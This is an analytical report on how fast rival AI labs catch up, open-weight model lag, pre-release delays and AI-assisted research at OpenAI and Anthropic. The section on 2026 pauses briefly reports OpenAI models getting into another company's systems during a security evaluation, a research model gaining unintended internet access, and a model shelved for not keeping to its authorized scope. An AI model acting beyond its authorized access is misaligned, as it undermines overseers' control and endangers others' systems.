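Rivals had some clues before OpenAI released o1-preview. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point to an earlier OpenAI paper on rewarding the individual steps of a solution, and to the company's hiring of Noam Brown, who had worked on planning in games. By mid-2024, they write, every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computation when they answer. DeepSeek had described GRPO, its reinforcement learning method, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

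Five other companies released reasoning models within eight months, on dates that Epoch AI lists:

| Model | Developer | Date | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (full version) | OpenAI | 5 Dec 2024 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| Grok-3 mini | xAI | 19 Feb 2025 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 Mar 2025 | 6.4 |
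| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 29 Apr 2025 | 7.5 |

Some of these companies had shown earlier previews, so if anything the dates are late.

DeepSeek could move quickly because it already had a strong pretrained model. It released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, less than four weeks later. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations for V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 for R1, so the reasoning training added about a fifth. Its estimate for o1 is much less certain. It is 4 × 10^25, ten times the R1 figure, and assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that post-training added little.

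DeepSeek published both the method and the weights for R1, so companies that came later had much less to work out. R1 also made some rivals more willing to share their own work. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5.

When DeepSeek caught up depends on the test. On several benchmarks, R1 reached scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach, 4.3 months earlier. On Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, R1 was still 12.1 points short, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with the updated R1-0528 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. On either test, the method had reached DeepSeek by January 2025 at the latest.

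OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-3 than about o1, yet rivals followed o1 much sooner, probably because they had less to rebuild. They could add new post-training to models they already owned, whereas following GPT-3 had required a huge pretraining run and software that hardly any company had. Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at MIT, makes a similar point in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. But AI companies also had far more money and chips in 2024 than in 2020, and two cases are too few to tell whether those resources or the type of method made the difference.

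### Distillation

Distillation gives a company some of a rival's capability without the method that produced it. DeepSeek openly distilled its own model, R1, by using its answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, where R1 scored 79.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% and 33.8% respectively. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, compared with the 15.5 trillion used to pretrain Kimi K2.

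Epoch AI compared the distilled models with ordinary ones to estimate how much pretraining computation distillation replaced. To match a distilled model, an ordinary one would have needed several times as much pretraining computation on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude more on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Such a large difference probably reflects the two tests more than general ability. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the pretraining computation needed several-fold over a broad range of tasks.

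Estimates of how much rivals secretly distil from closed models rest on accusations. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected as much as 100 billion tokens. Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI made a similar allegation against DeepSeek in a memo to US lawmakers, and that Google says someone prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it works. These companies are accusing competitors and have an interest in tighter rules. Distillation is a real and cheap technique, though, and Longpre doubts that anyone can prevent it entirely.

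Distillation can't help a rival catch up until the rival has access to the stronger model, so a company can delay copying by withholding its best model. Learning to reason in many different settings also usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a company that distils still has to build the environments and do that training itself.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5 in February 2026, six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5 scored 146.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, below Opus 4.6's 155.3 and about level with the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google released in June 2025. Fast Company Middle East, however, writes that competitors now match leading models in weeks, and GLM-5 is its main example.

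More careful measurements give a lag of months:

| How researchers measured the lag | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, ignoring differences that could be chance | Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3.5 (range 1.1 to 5.3) |
| ECI, ignoring differences that could be chance | Jan to May 2026 | 4 |
| ECI, open model must score higher | Jan to May 2026 | 6 |
| Nine public benchmarks, one at a time | Mid-2026 | 4 to 6 |
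| Eight private benchmarks, one at a time | Mid-2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, first leading model of each era | 2023 to 2024 | About 17 |
| Same | 2024 to 2025 | 8.5 |
| Same | 2025 to 2026 | 4.8 or 6 |

The 2026 figures in the table cover each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no frontier model was clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. To judge whether a frontier model was clearly better, Epoch resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index many times. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

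Counting an open model as caught up once its score is within the margin of error is generous to the open models. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. If the open model has to score higher, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. If it only has to be within the margin of error, K2.6 may already have caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag is shorter. Across the whole period, the lag is six months under the stricter rule and four under the looser one.

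The rise in Epoch AI's headline figure from 3 months to 4 is weak evidence that the gap widened. The estimate for the earlier period was 3.5 months, with a range that easily includes 4, and it averaged the lag over capability levels instead of days. The lag also varied a lot within that period. Open models had needed about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was roughly level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

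The table's private and public rows measure the delay on individual benchmarks rather than on a combined index. Each interval runs from when a closed model first reaches a given score on a benchmark, say 60%, to when an open model reaches it. Seventeen benchmarks provided about 110 such intervals. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks whose questions are public, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight whose questions are private.

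The usual explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily on tasks that resemble public benchmarks. If so, the private figure is more accurate than the public one, and the lag on real work could be even larger. But the private figure may be too high. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies so that the developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured host can lower an open model's score. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its models reach some scores earlier. The true gap probably lies between the public and private results.

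On both sets of benchmarks, the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and then grew. The method counts only gaps that open models have closed and dates each one by the open model's release, so recent lags don't look artificially short, as they did in the table of adoption lags. However, some of the data from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers, and one unusually strong open model can change the trend.

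### Is the catch-up time halving?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reached the opposite conclusion. They divided the history of language models into three eras and chose four benchmarks for each. They scaled the scores so that the era's best result on each benchmark was 100, and averaged them. They then measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of the era.

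In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed model, scored 75.7, while Llama 2 70B scored only 39.9. Open models didn't catch up until Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 in July 2024, almost 17 months after OpenAI made GPT-3.5 Turbo available to developers in March 2023. In the second era, which began with o1-preview, catching up took 8.5 months. In the third, which covers models that carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6. Cloutier and colleagues call the halving of the delay "remarkably consistent".

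The pattern depends a lot on which model each interval is measured from. The first era starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in the same month, March 2023, and starting with that model might have changed the first interval. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024, two months before open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose. The second interval would be 5.7 months if it were measured from the full version of o1, released in December 2024, because R1-0528 scored within a point of that model on the ECI. The sequence would then be 17, 5.7 and either 4.8 or 6 months, with little or no improvement between the last two eras.

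There are also only three intervals, and three catch-up times that varied randomly, with no trend, would still fall in descending order one time in six. Cloutier and colleagues chose the eras, models and benchmarks after seeing the outcomes, which makes a pattern easier to find. They had reasons for their choices, such as preferring newer benchmarks that models were less likely to have memorized, but other choices would also have been reasonable.

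Even if the lag has really halved, open models may not have come closer in capability. If the best open model always stayed 7 ECI points behind the best closed one, its lag in months would depend on how fast the frontier rose. The lag would be about 10.5 months at 8 points a year, the frontier's pace before April 2024, and 5.6 months at 15 points a year. Epoch AI's figures fit a steady gap better than a closing one, since the average difference was 7 points in the earlier period and 8 in 2026.

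Frontier models also improve while open models catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.5 twice by the time Kimi K2.6 matched it.

Cloutier and colleagues don't take equal benchmark scores to mean that two models are equally good. Kimi K3 beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their own work. They attribute this partly to better products built around Fable and partly to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks.

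### Equal capability without copying

None of these figures directly measures how fast methods spread. A company can match a rival by using a different method, discovering the same method independently, using more computation, or using distillation. It can also tune its model to the benchmark.

The leading closed companies often match each other too quickly to have copied a released model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 23 days later and scored 153.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed both scores 79 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release, and Meta's Muse Spark did so in April 2026. All these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI could hardly have studied Google's model, then trained and tested an equivalent, in 23 days. The companies must have been working in parallel,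 perhaps with methods they had learned long before from papers or new colleagues.

A method can also spread to another company without making that company's model as good as the originator's. AliceAI-Foundation uses Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention but does not match Moonshot's Kimi K3. Showing that a method has spread requires finding it in another company's recipe.

### How much do companies share?

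Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate progress that everyone shares from the advantages of particular companies. They collected training computation and scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Then they fitted this equation:

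ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c · log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training computation. The term δ_t is the same for every model from the same period, so it represents shared progress. The term ν_j is the same for every model from one company and represents what Mertens and colleagues call the company's "secret sauce". The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

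The estimate of β_c was 0.79, so ten times as much computation raised the left side by 0.79. After accounting for computation and company, models from the last of the three periods were 0.69 higher than models from the first, which is equivalent to using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much computation. Models from the middle period were already 0.70 higher, so all the measured shared progress came between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024.

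Differences between companies were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its computation and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Among models from the same company, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much from their computation as the least efficient tenth. Some of that difference comes from specialization, since a company may train one model for knowledge questions and another for code.

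Computation seemed to matter most at the frontier. The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 2 70B, and attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to computation. They conclude that no company is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to it.

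That percentage is uncertain because it relies on an outside website's guess that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 operations. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the amount. The guess is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a later model.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such guesses, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model, but their figure for V3's training computation seems too high. They calculate computation as 6 × parameters × tokens and get 10^25.8 operations, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate. That is close to the ratio of V3's total parameters to the parameters it uses for each token, so they seem to have counted every parameter in a mixture-of-experts model as if it were used for every token. This makes sparse models look less efficient than they are and attributes gains from a better method to computation.

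V3 scored 73.2%, which is 1.84 higher than Llama 2 70B on the equation's scale. Scaling explains about 1.5 of that difference with the paper's figure for V3's computation, but only about 0.5 with Epoch's. This comparison only indicates how sensitive the result is to the computation figure, because a proper correction would require refitting the whole equation, which would also change β_c.

The bigger limitation in measuring how fast advances spread is that the study treats each company's advantage as fixed for the whole period. If Google had a valuable method in 2023 and everyone else had it by 2024, the equation couldn't show the advantage disappearing. The data also end in March 2025, so they don't cover the open models of the past year and a half. They leave out reasoning models because nobody outside the companies knows how much computation those models use when answering, so the study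 can't show how reasoning methods spread. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, progress at the frontier depended less on training computation, although that remained the largest factor. The study is good evidence that companies with similar computation can get very different results, which would be surprising if every useful method reached everyone at once.

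### Can copying make up for less computation?

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI argues that copying probably can't make up for a gap that large.

Copying narrows the gap between two companies only if it helps the smaller one more. Suppose one company has 10 units of computation and another has 1. If both adopt a method that makes training three times as efficient, they have the equivalent of 30 units and 3, and the gap is still tenfold. The smaller company catches up only by adopting methods that the larger one already has or can't use. Larger companies also read papers and inspect open models, so they learn from smaller companies too. Some methods, like the Transformer, also give more benefit to the company that trains the larger model.

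The larger companies probably have the advantage in ideas, because they can test more of them and pay more for researchers, and most of the biggest innovations have come from them. But the smaller company has a reason to try risky methods that save computation, and DeepSeek has produced several good ideas.

Distillation helps a company that is behind much more than it helps the leader. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

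A company can have far less computation and still be only months behind, because the frontier moves so quickly. Suppose training computation at the frontier grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve threefold, for a combined growth of about 12-fold. A tenfold disadvantage then puts a company about 11 months behind. If distillation cuts that disadvantage to threefold, the lag falls to about five months, which is close to the measured lag. The inputs are rough and the agreement may be luck, but the calculation shows that the lag can be short even if rivals don't learn every unpublished method. The lag in months would grow if progress at the frontier slowed and the gap in computation stayed the same.

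R1 is the best counterexample to Epoch AI's argument, since DeepSeek apparently needed about a tenth of o1's computation. Epoch accepts that a breakthrough of that size could let a smaller company compete at the frontier for a while. But by the time DeepSeek fully caught up with o1, OpenAI had released o3. That model came out in April 2025 and scored about five points higher than R1-0528 on the ECI.

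The measured lag also depends on which companies choose to publish their weights. Meta, whose Llama models were once the leading open models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did the same with their next models, the open-weight lag would jump, even though no company had become slower at catching up.

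## How long do finished models wait before release?

Companies rarely say when they finished training a model, so outsiders can estimate the release delay for only a handful of models. The estimates range from a few weeks to about nine months and show no clear trend.

### Eight cases with dates

Of the models below, only GPT-4 and an unreleased Anthropic model codenamed Model 2 have a documented date for the end of training, and both dates are known only to the month. For the other models, the wait is counted from an assumed date, a vague remark or the first evidence that the model existed.

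| Model | Start of the count | Release | Time | Basis for the start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | March 2023 | 218 days | Documented |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 9 to 12 months before January 2025 | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months | Inferred from a remark |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | Same | October 2024 | 6 to 9 months | Inferred from the same remark |
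| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | July 2025, when OpenAI announced its result | Unreleased on 28 August 2025 | More than 4 weeks | End of training unknown |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025, when METR received a version | 7 August 2025 | 28 days | End of training unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-February 2026, end of training | 9 June 2026 | 114 days | Assumed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 August 2026, when OpenAI published its results | 3 September 2026 | 32 days | End of training unknown |
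| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026, end of training | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | 97 to 127 days so far | Documented |

Cloutier and colleagues counted the 218 days for GPT-4. OpenAI reports in the model's system card, a safety document, that training ended in August 2022. But OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 after that, so the 218 days probably include some post-training.

The Sonnet figures come from Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, about seven and three months before he wrote. He didn't make clear which version he meant, or whether he was counting from the end of pretraining or of post-training. The delay could therefore be anywhere from two to nine months.

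Cloutier and colleagues estimated a wait of 114 days for Fable 5, the version of Claude Mythos for general use. They assumed that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026 and counted the days until Fable's release in June. If Anthropic trained the model further in between, the wait after the last training was shorter.

OpenAI revealed Astra in a Sunday blog post with solutions to ten long-standing mathematics problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). A working version therefore existed at least 32 days before release. The released version may have finished training later, because OpenAI was still developing Astra in August.

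Model 2 is one of three unreleased Anthropic models that METR described in November 2026. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The first and last completed waits with a stated end of training, 218 days for GPT-4 and 114 for Fable 5, don't show that the delay has halved. The two models come from different companies, the start date for Fable 5's wait is a guess, and GPT-4's count probably includes months of extra training. Model 2 had also already waited about as long as Fable 5 when METR published its findings.

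### How often do companies release models?

The interval between releases is easier to measure than the delay before a release because both dates are public. Cloutier and colleagues report an average interval of 213 days in the first of their three eras of language models, 120 in the second and 51 in the third, which began in 2025.

The 51-day average seems to pool OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, each company released a model about every 102 days. Pooling also makes the eras hard to compare, because Anthropic never competed for the top scores in the second era and its models may not count towards the 120-day average. If one company releases a model every 120 days and a second company joins it at the same pace, the pooled interval falls to 60 days, although neither company has become faster. A change like that could explain most of the drop from 120 days to 51.

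Recent flagship releases show how large the effect is. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), 75 days later on 17 November. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Mediasat, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, 2026). Fable 5.1 came out in between, so the average interval was about 77 days. Together, the two companies would average a release about every 38 days.

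The result also depends on which models count. OpenAI sells a cheaper line called Sol alongside Astra, and Anthropic recommends its Opus models for everyday work. Including those lines would shorten both companies' intervals, even though their best models would not arrive any sooner.

### Why frequent releases can hide a long wait

A company can release models often and still keep each one for a long time, because several finished models can be waiting at once. If a company finishes and releases models at a steady pace, the number waiting is

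N = D / I,

where D is the release delay and I the release interval. Queueing theory calls this relationship Little's law. A company with a six-month delay that releases a model every two months has three finished models waiting. On 15 June, for example, these would be the models it finished at the start of January, March and May.

Anthropic's three unreleased models are a rough real example. The company finished one about every 38 days, measured from the middle of each period in which training ended. If each waited 114 days, as Fable 5 did on the assumed dates, then 114 / 38 = 3 models would be waiting, which is the number METR found. If each waited 38 days, only one would be waiting, but the public would see releases just as often. The match with METR's count is partly luck, since 114 days is an assumption and Anthropic may never release some of these models.

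A change in the delay does temporarily affect the interval between releases. Suppose the company with three models waiting cuts its delay from six months to two. It then needs only one model in the queue, so it releases two extra models during the changeover before returning to one every two months. Unlike a steady fast pace, a burst of releases can therefore be a sign that the delay is falling.

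### Several releases from one base model

Developers can shorten the release interval by continuing to train a model they already have instead of pretraining a new one. DeepSeek's V3, R1 and updated R1 shared one pretraining run and all came out within about five months. Olmo 3.1 Think extended the training of an earlier release. OpenAI appears to do something similar, since its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes large reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra".

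One model can also become two products. Mediasat reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards.

This practice makes it harder to say when a model was finished. Suppose a company completes pretraining on 1 January, spends two months on post-training for each new version, and releases each version a month later:

| Version | Post-training ends | Release | Months since post-training | Months since pretraining |
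|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 March | 1 April | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 May | 1 June | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 1 July | 1 August | 1 | 7 |

The release delay is one month when measured from the end of post-training. Measured from pretraining, it seems to grow from three months to seven, even though the company hasn't changed its schedule. The choice of starting point could change the measured delay for the same model by half a year.

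In this example, a post-training method that just misses the first version can go into the second two months later, but a new pretraining optimizer can't be used until another base model is trained.

### What makes the wait longer?

The part of pre-release safety testing done by outside evaluators is usually short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model gathered most of the entries and miclchen spot-checked them, so individual figures may be wrong.

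Among recent models, GPT-5 had the longest documented access. METR received a version four weeks before release and spent three weeks evaluating it. The UK's AI Security Institute got Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch and had three working days with Opus 4.6. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 over eight days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

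Outside tests of this length can't explain a wait of several months. They can also overlap with other work, so a longer test doesn't always mean an equally long delay. Outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its release, until late June, several weeks after it.

If a test finds a problem, fixing it can take longer than the test. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that recent evaluations of Astra couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI then slowed Astra's development and told the US government it planned to delay the release. OpenAI released the model 27 days after the announcement. It had not announced an earlier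 release date, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days the new safeguards added.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes moving Astra's training and evaluation to more isolated computer systems. Work that didn't yet meet the new security standards had to wait, and the company wrote that meeting them had delayed its frontier research. OpenAI also began to monitor every internal use of Astra that involved tools, which it estimated added about 20% to the inference computation being monitored.

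A shortage of chips can also delay a release. A company has to divide its chips between training, internal use and customers, and running a large model for customers may take more chips than the company can spare. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Sam Altman, its head, said the company had run out of GPUs. Subscribers to its most expensive plan got the model first, and others had to wait until the company had more chips.

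Companies also have a competitive reason to wait. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that a company with a model that speeds up research may prefer to use it privately, because selling access would give its competitors the same help. This incentive grows as models get better at research. But a company that keeps its best model private gives up revenue and risks losing customers to a rival's public model.

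### A model can have several release dates

Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities at first. Ordinary customers could use the model without them. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5.2, which is open only to organizations it has vetted. Anyone has been able to use Fable 5.2 since 9 November, but people who want the model without its safeguards and don't qualify for access are still waiting.

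Selected customers may also get a model early. On launch day, Anthropic published praise for Fable 5.2 from an engineer at the e-commerce company Shopify, quoted in TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. He must have used the model before its general release, so measuring to the public launch overstates the delay for companies like Shopify.

### The pauses of 2026

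OpenAI interrupted training twice in 2026, first after some of its models got into another company's systems during a security evaluation in July. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It held back its largest planned frontier run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI said some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

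Anthropic also slowed some of its work. On 31 August it wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. The company tested its defences with teams of AI agents and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause also covered internal use of frontier models.

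During that second pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

These events changed the schedule in different ways. A pause in training can push back a model's release without lengthening the delay between the end of training and release. Holding back a finished model lengthens that delay. A shelved model never gets a release date, so it is left out of any average of completed delays, which makes the average too low. If one model waits two months, another waits four and OpenAI never releases a third, the average is still three months.

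New models still came out that autumn despite the pauses. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 47 days after training resumed and reported that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. It might have come out sooner without the pause.

The dates of the pause also narrow down how long GPT-6.2 Astra waited for release. The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, and the model was released 58 days after the pause began. If the pause stopped all training of the model, OpenAI finished training it either before the pause, at least 58 days before release, or after the pause, at most 47 days before release.

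Fable 5.2 may be one of the three internal models that METR described, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. If it was Model 2, it was released 101 to 131 days after it finished training. If it was the last of the three, which finished training in September or October, the delay was 9 to 69 days.

### Is the gap between internal and public models growing?

Delaney and Acharya argued in August 2025 that companies were increasingly holding back models well ahead of their public ones, and that the gap could widen. Their example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI did not plan to release it for months.

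Altman gave a different account that October. He said OpenAI was testing prototypes and separate components but had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than the public ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The two accounts may be compatible, because a mathematics model could be far ahead in one subject without being a complete product. Altman's remark is also more than a year old, and by August 2026 OpenAI had Astra, which it called substantially more capable than the best model it was then selling.

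The newest evidence concerns Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR saw test scores for three internal models that were higher than those of any model the public had seen. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that METR had received scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

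These scores show that a gap existed in October. Whether it has grown depends on both the length of the wait and the pace of progress, since

capability gap = release delay × progress per unit of time.

When GPT-4 was waiting for release, the best ECI score was rising by about 8 points a year. At that pace, a 218-day wait leaves the public about 4.8 points behind. The best score has risen faster since April 2024, by about 15 points a year, so a 114-day wait now leaves the public about 4.7 points behind. By this rough estimate, the gap is almost the same even though the wait is about half as long.

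METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, the new one would be 28.5, and a 114-day wait would leave the public 8.9 points behind instead of 4.7, even though no model waited any longer. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could still fit a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos, and that the internal models rule this out. The newest scores changed the estimate less than that suggests. They raised it from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to about 1.9, a small change compared with METR's interval. The comparison also works only if every model has the same kind of date. Dating public models by release and internal ones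 by the end of training would make recent progress look too fast. With a 114-day delay and a true pace of 15 points a year, this mistake would add about 4.7 points to the last year's rise and make progress seem 1.3 times as fast as it was.

The dated cases don't show companies waiting longer now than they did with GPT-4. The capability gap between Anthropic's released and unreleased models may still have grown in 2026, because its models improved faster. Fable 5.2 came out four days after METR's report and may have closed part of that gap, depending on how it compares with the unreleased models.

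## Is AI assistance speeding the path from idea to trained model?

AI tools have made parts of this path much faster, especially coding. It is harder to tell whether the whole path has become shorter, because the companies collect most of the data themselves and mainly measure how much work AI does, not how soon that work reaches a model. The strongest outside evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before.

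### Choosing what to try

People still make most of the choices about what to research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) breaks down the output of the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code for a researcher) by category of research work. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

Models seem to be getting better at research judgment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test based on 129 moments when one of the company's researchers had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude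 Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment overall. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. A researcher deciding whether to follow a model's advice doesn't know whether their own plan is strong or weak.

Agents do best when they can check their ideas against a clear score. In another Anthropic experiment, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computation. But people had chosen the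 problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that agents do little of the planning.

### Writing the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

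Output per person is a slightly better guide to how much sooner projects finish than the share of code Claude writes, which doesn't measure speed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Staff surveys are also weak evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was four times as much, but the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, people who used its best internal model estimated their own gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express.

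METR gave the October answers very little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff had answered informal polls on Slack without much thought, and that one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and noted that people are bad at estimating such effects.

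Faster coding has also moved some of the delay to code review. As engineers at Anthropic merged more code, human review became a bottleneck, and the company now has Claude check every proposed change as well. Anthropic estimates that this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### Running experiments

Researchers spend much of their day on tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) argues that AI systems can now work independently for long enough to do these tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but some data from OpenAI support his claim.

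In August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of computation also grew a lot over that period, so the increase can't all be due to agents.

OpenAI's most widely reported figure is that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or about 25 hours of combined agent time for every eight hours a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An hour-long agent run also adds the same amount to the total whether it succeeds or fails.

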